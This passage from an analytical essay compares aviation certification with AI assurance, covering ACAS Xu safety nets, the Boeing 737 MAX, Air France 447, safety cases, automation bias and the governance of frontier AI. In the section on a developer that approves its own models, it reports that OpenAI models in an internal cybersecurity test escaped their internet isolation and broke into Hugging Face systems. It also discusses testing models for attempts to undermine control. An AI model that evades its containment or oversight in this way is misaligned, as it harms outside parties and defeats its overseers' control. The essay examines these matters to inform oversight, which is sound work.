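Later designs keep part of the table as a backup. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) proposed a hybrid that divides the possible inputs into boxes and uses formal verification to check whether the network agrees with the table in each one. Where verification cannot confirm agreement, the aircraft carries the table's entries for that box and uses them instead of the network.

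*On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, by engineers at the German Aerospace Center, replaces the proofs with an exhaustive check. The engineers trained networks on every entry in two simplified collision-avoidance tables, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran every entry through the networks and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In flight, the system checks the stored answers first and uses the network only if there is none for that input. Overfitting, normally a fault, is harmless here because the network will never receive an input outside the table.

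| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Corrections stored (approximate) | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Size of networks and corrections | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Size of a plain list with one byte per answer | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

The combined system always agrees with the table, however poor the network is, since a worse network just needs more corrections. The engineers argue that this satisfies EASA's objective LM-04, because the gap between performance in development and in service is zero. Each answer takes less than a tenth of a millisecond on a desktop computer, and the system needs one per second.

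The guarantee covers only the points in the table. The system rounds a real encounter to the nearest point, whereas the original tables interpolate between several. The test system is also much smaller than the real one, and its version for turns fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second. The engineers warn that a full version would be considerably larger.

The claimed memory saving is smaller than it appears, because the engineers compare their results with at least 4 GiB (4,096 MiB) for a table-based ACAS X, and that figure is for a much larger table. A plain list of the answers in their own tables would be smaller than their safety nets, as the last row shows. They estimate that more efficient storage could reduce the larger safety net to about 20 MiB. Without using a network, Boniol and colleagues compressed each 944-megabyte ACAS Xu table to between 1.8 and 2.8 megabytes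 by merging repeated patterns, without changing any answer. Their version leaves out the scores, so it cannot handle several intruders at once.

Safety nets also need a correct answer for every possible input, which the landing aid does not have. At 256 shades of grey, even the 8-by-16-pixel format in the GE report would allow about $10^{308}$ different images. Nobody can check them all or write a formula that picks out the ones that show a runway.

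### Widening the permitted use in steps

When nobody can check every input, a manufacturer can begin with the conditions it understands best. Military flight testers call this envelope expansion. An aircraft's envelope is the range of speeds, heights and other conditions in which it can fly safely. In an op-ed for Breaking Defense, O'Connor, a US Space Force officer and former flight test engineer, recommends the method for AI. Testers begin in the "heart of the envelope", where they have most confidence in the design. After taxi tests, the first flight is often just a take-off, a short circuit and a landing. Testers then expand outwards in small steps, and use the results to set the limits for ordinary pilots.

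The landing aid might start with dry runways in clear daylight at ten airports. If 3,000 approaches there produced no dangerous errors, the rate of such errors in those conditions would be below about one in 1,000 approaches, at 95% confidence. The manufacturer could then add wet runways, and later snow. Software could enforce each limit by switching the display off outside the approved conditions.

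This works well for aircraft because a small change in speed usually has a small effect (engineers know some of the exceptions, such as flutter). It is less certain that a small change will have a small effect on a neural network's output. In one of Bak and Tran's near collisions, the network's advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the aircraft met. The intruder had just passed directly behind the aircraft, where the bearing angle's value jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, so a tiny change in position caused a large change in the network's input.

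The number of steps is another difficulty. The landing aid's operational design domain contains 18,000 combinations of light, weather and runway, and testing each with 3,000 approaches would take 54 million approaches. Testers have to group conditions together and assume that the network behaves the same way under all the conditions in a group. O'Connor acknowledges that an AI's envelope may have many more dimensions than an aircraft's, and that the envelope may keep changing if the system keeps learning. An update could then invalidate limits that testers had established.

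### Where there is no fallback or no check

All of these designs need a safe fallback for when the monitor triggers. According to *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), the usual response under F3269 is for a drone to end its flight or circle where it is. The German Aerospace Center designed a cargo drone that ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable because it flies over unpopulated land. An airliner cannot end its flight this way. It can climb away from a foggy runway, but if it is short of fuel and every airport within range is also in fog, it needs a second way to land.

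The monitor also needs a way to recognise danger that is simpler than the task. Collision avoidance has one, since a few lines of code can calculate whether two aircraft are getting too close. Checking whether a neural network has missed a person on the runway in a camera image is much harder. Without another sensor that detects people, the monitor would have to interpret the image as well as the network does. It would probably be a network too, and would need the high assurance level that the design was meant to avoid.

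Open-ended text is even harder to check. If a language model drafts prescriptions, a conventional program can compare each dose with a table of maximum doses and send any that exceed the limit to a pharmacist. This would catch a misplaced decimal point that makes a dose ten times too large, but not the wrong drug at a normal dose. No such table exists for general medical advice. A developer could have a second language model check the first, but if both were trained on much the same text, they may well make the same errors.

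A model's actions are easier to limit than its words. If a model can make payments, ordinary software can block any payment above $500, whatever the model outputs, though this limit would not stop a $499 payment to the wrong person.

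## Deciding who approves the system, and on what argument

Once the landing aid has test results, a monitor and a fallback, somebody has to decide whether they are enough. That could be a regulator, the manufacturer's own staff acting for the regulator, an accredited outside company, or the manufacturer alone. The approver needs the expertise to recognise a bad assumption, access to the documents and people that would reveal it, and enough independence to refuse approval when a delay would be expensive.

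| Approver | Example | Expertise | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The FAA, for a type certificate | Often behind the manufacturer on new technology | Can withhold approval until it gets what it asks for | Strong on paper, but open to pressure from industry and politicians |
| Manufacturer's staff, for the regulator | Boeing engineers who make findings for the FAA | Usually the best available | Nearly complete | Weak, because the manufacturer employs them |
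| Accredited third party | European "notified bodies", which assess medical devices | Varies | Whatever a law or contract provides | Moderate, because the manufacturer usually chooses and pays them |
| Manufacturer alone | An AI company that releases a chatbot | Usually the best available | Complete | None |

Armed forces, which approve most of their own systems, are closest to the last row.

The people with the most expertise and access tend to be the least independent. Regulators often deal with this through delegation, which means letting a manufacturer's own staff make findings for the regulator. A new airliner needs thousands of findings, and the FAA cannot employ enough specialists to make them all. It used to appoint individual engineers at each manufacturer, who reported to FAA specialists. Under a newer programme, Organization Designation Authorization, it authorises a whole company,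 which selects the engineers and has them report to its own managers.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing staff did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX under this programme. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth variant, so Boeing needed only an amended type certificate, for which the FAA concentrates on what has changed. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo led Boeing to cut costs and protect the production schedule. Boeing also wanted airlines' 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed any.

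The MAX's engines were larger and further forward than those of earlier 737s, which tended to push the nose up when the aircraft was already flying at a steep angle. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the MAX would feel the same to pilots as the previous generation (Fortune, 2020).

A vane on each side of the nose measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. Pilots could interrupt it with a switch on the control column, but if the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS started again. MCAS used only one of the two vanes at a time, so a single broken vane could set it off repeatedly. Boeing originally limited each activation to 0.6 degrees of tail movement.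 It raised the limit to 2.5 degrees during development, and some of the FAA staff involved did not know.

Boeing graded a false activation in normal flight as a major failure condition, two grades below catastrophic. It assumed pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. But in 2012, according to Fortune, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and concluded that the result could be catastrophic.

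The grade changed the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000. Suppose 1,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year, for a total of 3 million hours. The limit for a major failure condition, $10^{-5}$ per hour, would allow about 30 false activations a year. The limit for a catastrophic one, $10^{-9}$ per hour, would allow one about every 330 years. Aviation also bans single failures with catastrophic effects, so a catastrophic grade would have ruled out relying on one vane, however reliable.

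Boeing's assumption about pilots was especially weak because the company had left MCAS out of their manuals. Congressional investigators quoted by Good Morning America found that Boeing had failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and had played down its novelty "to avoid greater FAA scrutiny" and extra pilot training.

On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157. In both cases, a false reading from one angle-of-attack sensor triggered MCAS, an automated flight-control function, which kept pushing the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. Between the two crashes, the FAA reminded pilots of an existing checklist and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on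 a fix. The FAA's analysis had estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

Regulators around the world grounded the MAX after the second crash. When the FAA cleared it to fly again in late 2020, MCAS compared both vanes and could no longer activate repeatedly on the same high reading.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blames the aircraft's two crashes on both Boeing's assumptions and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation. Boeing and the FAA had both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. The committee took this as evidence against the regulations, since two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed in less than five months. The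 FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, had told the committee in 2019 that the certification system was not broken but could improve.

Delegation probably made the failure more likely, because the people who knew most about the hazard worked for the company that would lose money if they raised it. But the assumption that pilots would react within four seconds was consistent with FAA guidance, so an independent engineer might well have accepted it too. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* adds that the FAA sometimes overruled its own technical experts, which a ban on delegation would not have prevented.

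Congress kept delegation but tightened it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer selects for delegated work, and managers face penalties for interfering with these employees. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it checks the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must also tell the FAA about any system that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command.

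### Whether certified software has caused a crash

Levy and Perl repeat the claim that no airliner has crashed because software certified under DO-178 failed. The MAX crashes arguably don't contradict it. MCAS moved the tail in response to a high reading, as its programmers intended, and would have passed tests based on the detailed software requirements.

The House committee, however, found that MCAS did not meet its own design requirements, including one that it must not interfere with a pilot's recovery from a dive. The code therefore seems to have matched its detailed specification, while the system as a whole broke a broader requirement that no test of the code alone could check.

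DO-178 doesn't settle whether the requirements themselves are safe. That judgement belongs to the safety assessment, which is where Boeing went wrong.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is supposed to make such judgements visible. Several industries that run dangerous machinery use them, including nuclear power and rail, and UL 4600 is a standard for safety cases for self-driving cars. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common format with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. An argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Boeing did not write a safety case for MCAS, but its reasoning could be set out like this:

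- Claim: A false MCAS activation will not cause a crash.
  - Argument: The pilots will counter it before they lose control.
    - Claim: They will recognise the problem without having heard of MCAS.
      - Evidence: Simulator tests, which left out the other alarms that a broken vane sets off.
    - Claim: They will respond within about four seconds.
      - Evidence: General guidance on reaction times, which the test pilot's 10 seconds contradicted.
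    - Claim: Repeated activations are no worse than one.
      - Evidence: None, only an assumption that pilots would fully correct each activation.

The top claim depends on three claims about pilots, and the evidence for all three is poor. Anyone who saw this outline could have asked Boeing to test in a simulator how ordinary airline crews respond to a broken vane. But the reasoning was spread across many documents and meetings, and few people saw all of it.

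Nancy Leveson, who helped run the experiment with 27 versions of one program, has long objected that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. An engineer assigned to argue that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. Reviewers given a tidy argument tend to check the steps it contains and overlook missing ones. Leveson thinks engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

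The objection is serious. Boeing already had the test pilot's result when it settled on the lower grade, and a safety case would not have forced anyone to include it. But Boeing never wrote down its assumption about short circuits in the 787's battery, and an unwritten assumption is very hard for an outsider to challenge. The bias comes mainly from who writes the case and what they stand to gain, so the best remedy is probably to have someone else write the opposing case.

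### General-purpose models

A safety case is hard to write for a model with no fixed use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe such cases as arguments about deployment "in a given context", and a chatbot's context includes any use its users think of. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) still proposed the method for such systems. It urged governments both to encourage companies to write safety cases and to consider using them to check compliance with future regulation.

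Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, explain why the classical method fits these models badly. Developers discover what a model can do after training it, instead of specifying this beforehand. Many of its tasks have no agreed correct answer. And a supplier may change a model without notifying the companies that build products on it. Their template offers reusable patterns for these situations. Each pattern specifies what kind of claim to make, which arguments can support it, and what evidence those arguments need.

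A developer can avoid listing every use of a model by arguing that the model cannot do a particular harmful thing, such as break into a well-defended network, whatever users ask for. But this argument stops working as models improve. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its next high-performance model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety framework. A developer in that position has to show instead that its safeguards work against people who are trying to defeat them.

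Another pattern compares the model with whatever it replaces. The paper's main case study is a government system that evaluates bids for contracts. Such decisions often have no answer key, so a developer might argue that the system is no worse than human evaluators. This is reasonable if somebody has measured how good the human evaluators are, but often nobody has. The errors can also differ even when the error rates are equal. Suppose people and the model each misjudge 5% of bids. Different people will usually make different mistakes, but every copy of the model may overrate bids that use the same phrase, and a bidder who discovers it could win contracts across the whole government.

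#### When an approval stops being valid

A safety argument applies to a particular version of a model. Aircraft approvals have the same limitation, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows that an inherited approval can fail badly when a manufacturer presents a new hazard as a small change. For AI, the change could be a new round of training, access to a new tool, or different instructions.

Aviation's rules for software tools are useful here. Engineers who use a program to check other programs may have to qualify it first. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, summarises what happens when they want to use it again:

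- If nothing has changed, the qualification carries over.
- If only the tool's surroundings have changed, it carries over once the applicant shows that the new surroundings are equivalent.
- If the tool itself has changed, the applicant has to analyse the effects and requalify the parts they touch.

The burden of proof is on the applicant, and an approval lapses by default.

Zietsman accepts that DO-178C's tracing of requirements does not work for a neural network, but argues that it could work for the documents that govern one, such as the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before the user's first message). Zietsman wants each document to state how to verify each instruction and when the document expires. For example, a hospital's instructions for a model that checks prescriptions could name the model version and drug list they were written for, and require a review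 when either changes.

That would be sensible and take little effort, but few organisations seem to do it. Zietsman reports that 37% of AI governance documents in a related study fell below a quality threshold. However, the scoring used ideas from Zietsman's own framework, and the study did not show that better documents lead to fewer accidents. A model can also fail to follow an instruction that is complete.

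### A developer that approves its own models

AI developers currently make most of these decisions themselves. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Senior leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into three stages. A safety review has to assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. The table is based on *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an account of the document in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞.

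| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, for real work outside isolation | Alignment, programs that detect dangerous requests, and monitoring |
| External deployment | The public and other organisations | Alignment, programs that detect dangerous requests, and investigation afterwards |

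Before employees can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it tries to get around security restrictions and replays records of earlier programming work to see how it behaves. Leaving isolation is a large step because the model then has access to the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. This staged process resembles envelope expansion in flight testing, because each stage provides evidence for the next.

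The research stage matters more for AI than for aircraft. An airliner cannot hurt a passenger before it leaves the factory, but an AI model can cause harm while it is still being tested. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models got past the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so an approval process that began shortly before release would not have examined it.

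OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation for review before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

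卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the guidelines address confirmation bias by requiring a dissenting report from a colleague outside the group that wrote the safety case. This colleague looks for holes in the case and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. OpenAI is also supposed to have a plan ready for pausing every affected training run if a new security flaw or another discovery could invalidate the case.

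A written dissent might well have revealed the test pilot's 10 seconds. But the dissenter, the leaders with vetoes and the training team all work for the same company, and some of them may lose money or status if a model is late. The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reports that two employees had warned executives about weak security months before the July break-in. Executives told them that tests had to move quickly so that models could come out on time, a schedule pressure similar to Boeing's. OpenAI told the newspaper that it was committed to safety and acted promptly on reported problems.

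Dissent also depends on job security. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni describe being fired from OpenAI's safety and alignment staff, where Wang had helped lead work on safety cases. By their account, they had followed the working norms of the time, and their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts. This is only one side of an employment dispute. Still, employees of AI developers have no equivalent of the specific protection that the 2020 aviation law gives engineers who make safety findings.

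### Outside auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors should check developers' safety and security claims, as accountants check a company's finances. The auditors would interview staff and see confidential material such as model internals, training records and minutes of safety decisions. They would examine the whole company, because a model can do harm before anyone outside the company has used it.

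Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and a wider view of the company. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

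People from aviation could easily misread AI Assurance Levels, because aviation's assurance levels reflect how much harm a component could do. An AI Assurance Level describes how much confidence an audit justifies. A dangerous model could therefore be at level 4 if its audit was thorough, even if the auditors' findings were unfavorable.

Auditors may hesitate to criticise a company that pays them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between audit firms and AI companies, and work on standard terms, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want a separate body to inspect the auditors. Auditors would state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings would expire automatically when those assumptions no longer hold.

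A trial of something similar began in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations that will examine its models and safeguards: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months inside OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine attempts to control them. Apollo may publish the conditions and limits of its work, which will let readers judge how much to trust its findings. Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

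The dispute over the trial is mostly about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the pilot falls short of Altman's promise.

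Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need wide access because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that some risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on its model, for example on whether its monitors cover every use. The argument is convincing, although Apollo would benefit from more access and more work of this kind.

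Auditors also have difficulty keeping up with new models. If a developer releases a new version every six weeks, two or three will appear during Apollo's four months on site. Findings about a company's procedures can outlast a single model, which is a good reason to audit the company as well as its products.

These arrangements are voluntary, and OpenAI could end them or decline to repeat them. Illinois, by contrast, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 under SB 315, which was signed in July 2026. It is the first state law to require such audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits' usefulness will depend largely on how independent the auditors are and what developers have to show them.

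### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

European law already assigns approvers by type of product. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before putting the system on the market. In this assessment, the provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight.

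For most of the Act's listed high-risk uses, including hiring, education and credit, providers assess their own systems. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, must assess some biometric systems if the provider has not fully applied the official European standards. When AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices, that assessment also covers the AI requirements. Aircraft follow EASA's separate rules. Levy and Perl cite the legal scholar Martin Ebers, who criticises the Act because providers largely certify their own compliance.

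These requirements were originally due to apply to the listed uses from August 2026 and to regulated products from August 2027. The amending law of July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, respectively. Until those dates, most providers of high-risk AI do not have to complete a conformity assessment under the Act.

General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment. Their providers have separate duties, which are stricter for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than $10^{25}$ calculations. Providers of models with systemic risk have to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company intends to meet these duties and comply with California's law on frontier AI. It covers models OpenAI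 has released and, in some cases, models it uses internally, where the concern is that they might get around oversight.

Both sets of rules apply when someone builds a high-risk product on a general-purpose model. Suppose a company sells hospitals a tool that uses another developer's language model to flag overdoses. The tool would probably count as a medical device, and a notified body might assess it with one version of the model. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if the developer switches to a version that misses more overdoses, the company can't request a new assessment until it notices the change. Its contract should therefore require the developer to keep the model fixed until the company agrees to an update.

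## Training and licensing the people who use the system

Approvals often depend on assumptions about a system's users. One such assumption is that pilots in clear weather will notice when a landing aid shows the wrong distance. Aviation tries to make such assumptions true by qualifying each pilot for a particular aircraft and retesting them regularly.

| Requirement | What the pilot has to do | What it guards against |
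|---|---|---|
| Licence and medical certificate | Pass theory exams, flight tests and health checks | Pilots without the basic skills or fitness to fly |
| Type rating | Complete a course on one model, then fly it under supervision | Habits from another aircraft that don't suit this one |
| Recent experience | Fly often enough to keep the rating valid | Skills that fade with disuse |
| Recurrent training and checks | Handle failures in a simulator, and fly with an examiner | Forgotten emergency procedures and bad habits |
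| Crew resource management | Practise sharing tasks and challenging each other | One pilot's mistake that the other doesn't correct |

The crew of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009, had met the legal requirements. The French accident investigator, the BEA, listed their qualifications in its final report (2012). The captain had almost 11,000 flying hours, but he failed a test flight when he moved to the Airbus A330 in January 2007 and needed another month of training before he passed. One of the copilots had not landed an A330 since early March 2009, so he flew the outward leg to Rio de Janeiro to keep his rating valid.

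Some skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures and recognising abnormal situations. US rules reflect this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly without passengers in good visibility, but can fly on instruments only after a break of six months or less.

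### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, the A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at about 35,000 feet with 228 people on board. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two copilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes used to measure airspeed, and the readings began to disagree. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched to a mode with less protection against a stall, which happens when the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

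The engines and controls still worked, and the wrong speed readings lasted about a minute at most. All three pilots had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator during the previous year. The procedure relied on setting a suitable nose angle and engine power, but neither copilot called for it. The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds without either copilot mentioning it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but nobody identified the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes after he returned, killing everyone on board.

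The warning's design made the stall harder to recognise. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings of the wing's angle and the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he responded by pulling the nose up, which silenced it.

The BEA found that the copilots had never practised the procedure, or manual flying, at high altitude. Regulations did not require teamwork training for two copilots flying without their captain. The captain had not clearly said who was in charge, and the role had fallen to the copilot with less than half the other's flying hours.

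The accident also exposed a weakness in the safety assessment, which had classed a total loss of airspeed readings as a major failure condition. The assessment assumed that pilots would keep control of the aircraft, work out what was wrong and find the right procedure. But a crew that loses control in the first few seconds is unlikely to manage the other two steps, so those steps add little protection. (Boeing later made a similar assumption about 737 MAX pilots, whom it had not told about MCAS.) Other crews had failed to follow the airspeed procedure in earlier incidents, but their aircraft had stayed close to their flight paths, so the airline, Airbus and the authorities thought the risk was under control. According to the BEA, the certification process included no method for verifying that a training programme was adequate.

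### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid, or to miss events that it fails to report. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested it in a simulated flight task. Skitka's NASA report *Automation* gives the details. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever one of 100 events occurred. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

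Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

This is a problem for any safety assessment that treats a person as an independent backup. The aid missed 6% of all events, and students working alone missed 3% of those. If the aid had not changed how the students behaved, the share that both missed would have been

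$$0.06\times0.03\approx0.002$$

Students who had the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, so the actual share was

$$0.06\times0.41\approx0.025$$

The combination was about 14 times worse than the separate figures suggest.

The experiment tested students in a basic simulator, so its results are a poor guide to how often airline pilots make these mistakes. A certified aid would also be wrong far less often than the one tested. Even so, the aid helped overall, raising the average number of correct responses from about 84 to 89 out of 100. The experiment is evidence that people check less when they have an aid, but it is weaker evidence of how much less a professional would check.

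Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students. Telling them they had to verify every instruction made no significant difference, nor did a "Verify" prompt on the screen or a second crew member. Explaining automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on missed events. Training may therefore help people question a bad instruction without helping them notice that an aid has missed something.

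In a later study, Skitka gave 70 students written scenarios that stated what the aid recommended, what the gauges showed, and how reliable each was. Most students followed the more reliable source, which suggests that people follow bad instructions mainly because they don't look at the other evidence. Designers could therefore show the conflicting reading next to the recommendation.

### Loss of skill

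Casner and colleagues used a simulator to test 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours. Most could still fly accurately by hand, but the pilots had more trouble with the mental tasks that computers normally handle. Without the navigation computer, only one of the 16 completed an arrival, an approach and a go-around without a significant error.

The researchers also made every airspeed reading wrong, much as happened on Air France 447 five years earlier. All 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 15 followed the false readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the group set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they had practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures.

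The study was small and had no comparison group of pilots who rarely used automation, so it cannot show that automation caused the errors. The other pilot in the cockpit had also been told not to offer advice. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a larger study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, found that hand-flying skills fade too. Long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, flew a manual approach less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

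The best-known evidence from medicine concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for growths that could become cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of precancerous growth, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the next three months, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 procedures they did without AI.

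The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, but AI may not have caused it. The study was observational, the two groups of patients differed, and Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), points out that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that their habits may have changed instead.

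A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
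|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group was significantly worse after AI than before it. But the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. Their margin of error also includes a decline somewhat smaller than the Polish one. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study. The effect is plausible but not yet proven. Hospitals could find out whether it affects their own staff by continuing to measure performance without AI.

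### A type rating for an AI system

A course for the landing aid could begin with its operational design domain. Pilots would learn, for example, that it works on dry runways in daylight and that nobody has tested it on snow. They would also practise recognising when conditions have moved outside that domain, because this can happen during an approach.

Training would next cover known failure patterns. A pilot who knows that the aid can confuse a ploughed strip with the runway will know when to check it against other instruments. A general warning that the aid "may make mistakes" is of little use. For this training to work, the manufacturer would have to share its test results for each condition, including the bad results.

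Users also need practice with faults that instructors inject without warning, since real ones may be too rare to learn from. If a model that checks prescriptions makes one dangerous error in 10,000 outputs and a pharmacist reviews 200 outputs a day, the pharmacist will encounter an error about once every 50 working days. The hospital could plant one false output a day and have software remove it before it reaches a patient. This would also measure the pharmacist's performance. If the pharmacist caught 300 planted errors in a row, the hospital could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 1 in 100 errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to vary, or the pharmacist would learn to spot only those.

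Working regularly without the system would help users keep their own skills. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. It also warns of "never-skilling", in which trainees rely on AI before they have learned to do the work themselves.

Users may have to requalify when the model changes. An update can improve average accuracy and still introduce errors that users have never seen. Boeing 777 pilots take a five-day course before they fly the 787. If a developer released a new model every six weeks, a course of that length would take up a sixth of each user's working time. It would be more practical to run the old and new versions on the same cases and train users only on important differences. If there are too many for a short course, the hospital or airline should probably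 skip that update.

### Proposals and legal duties

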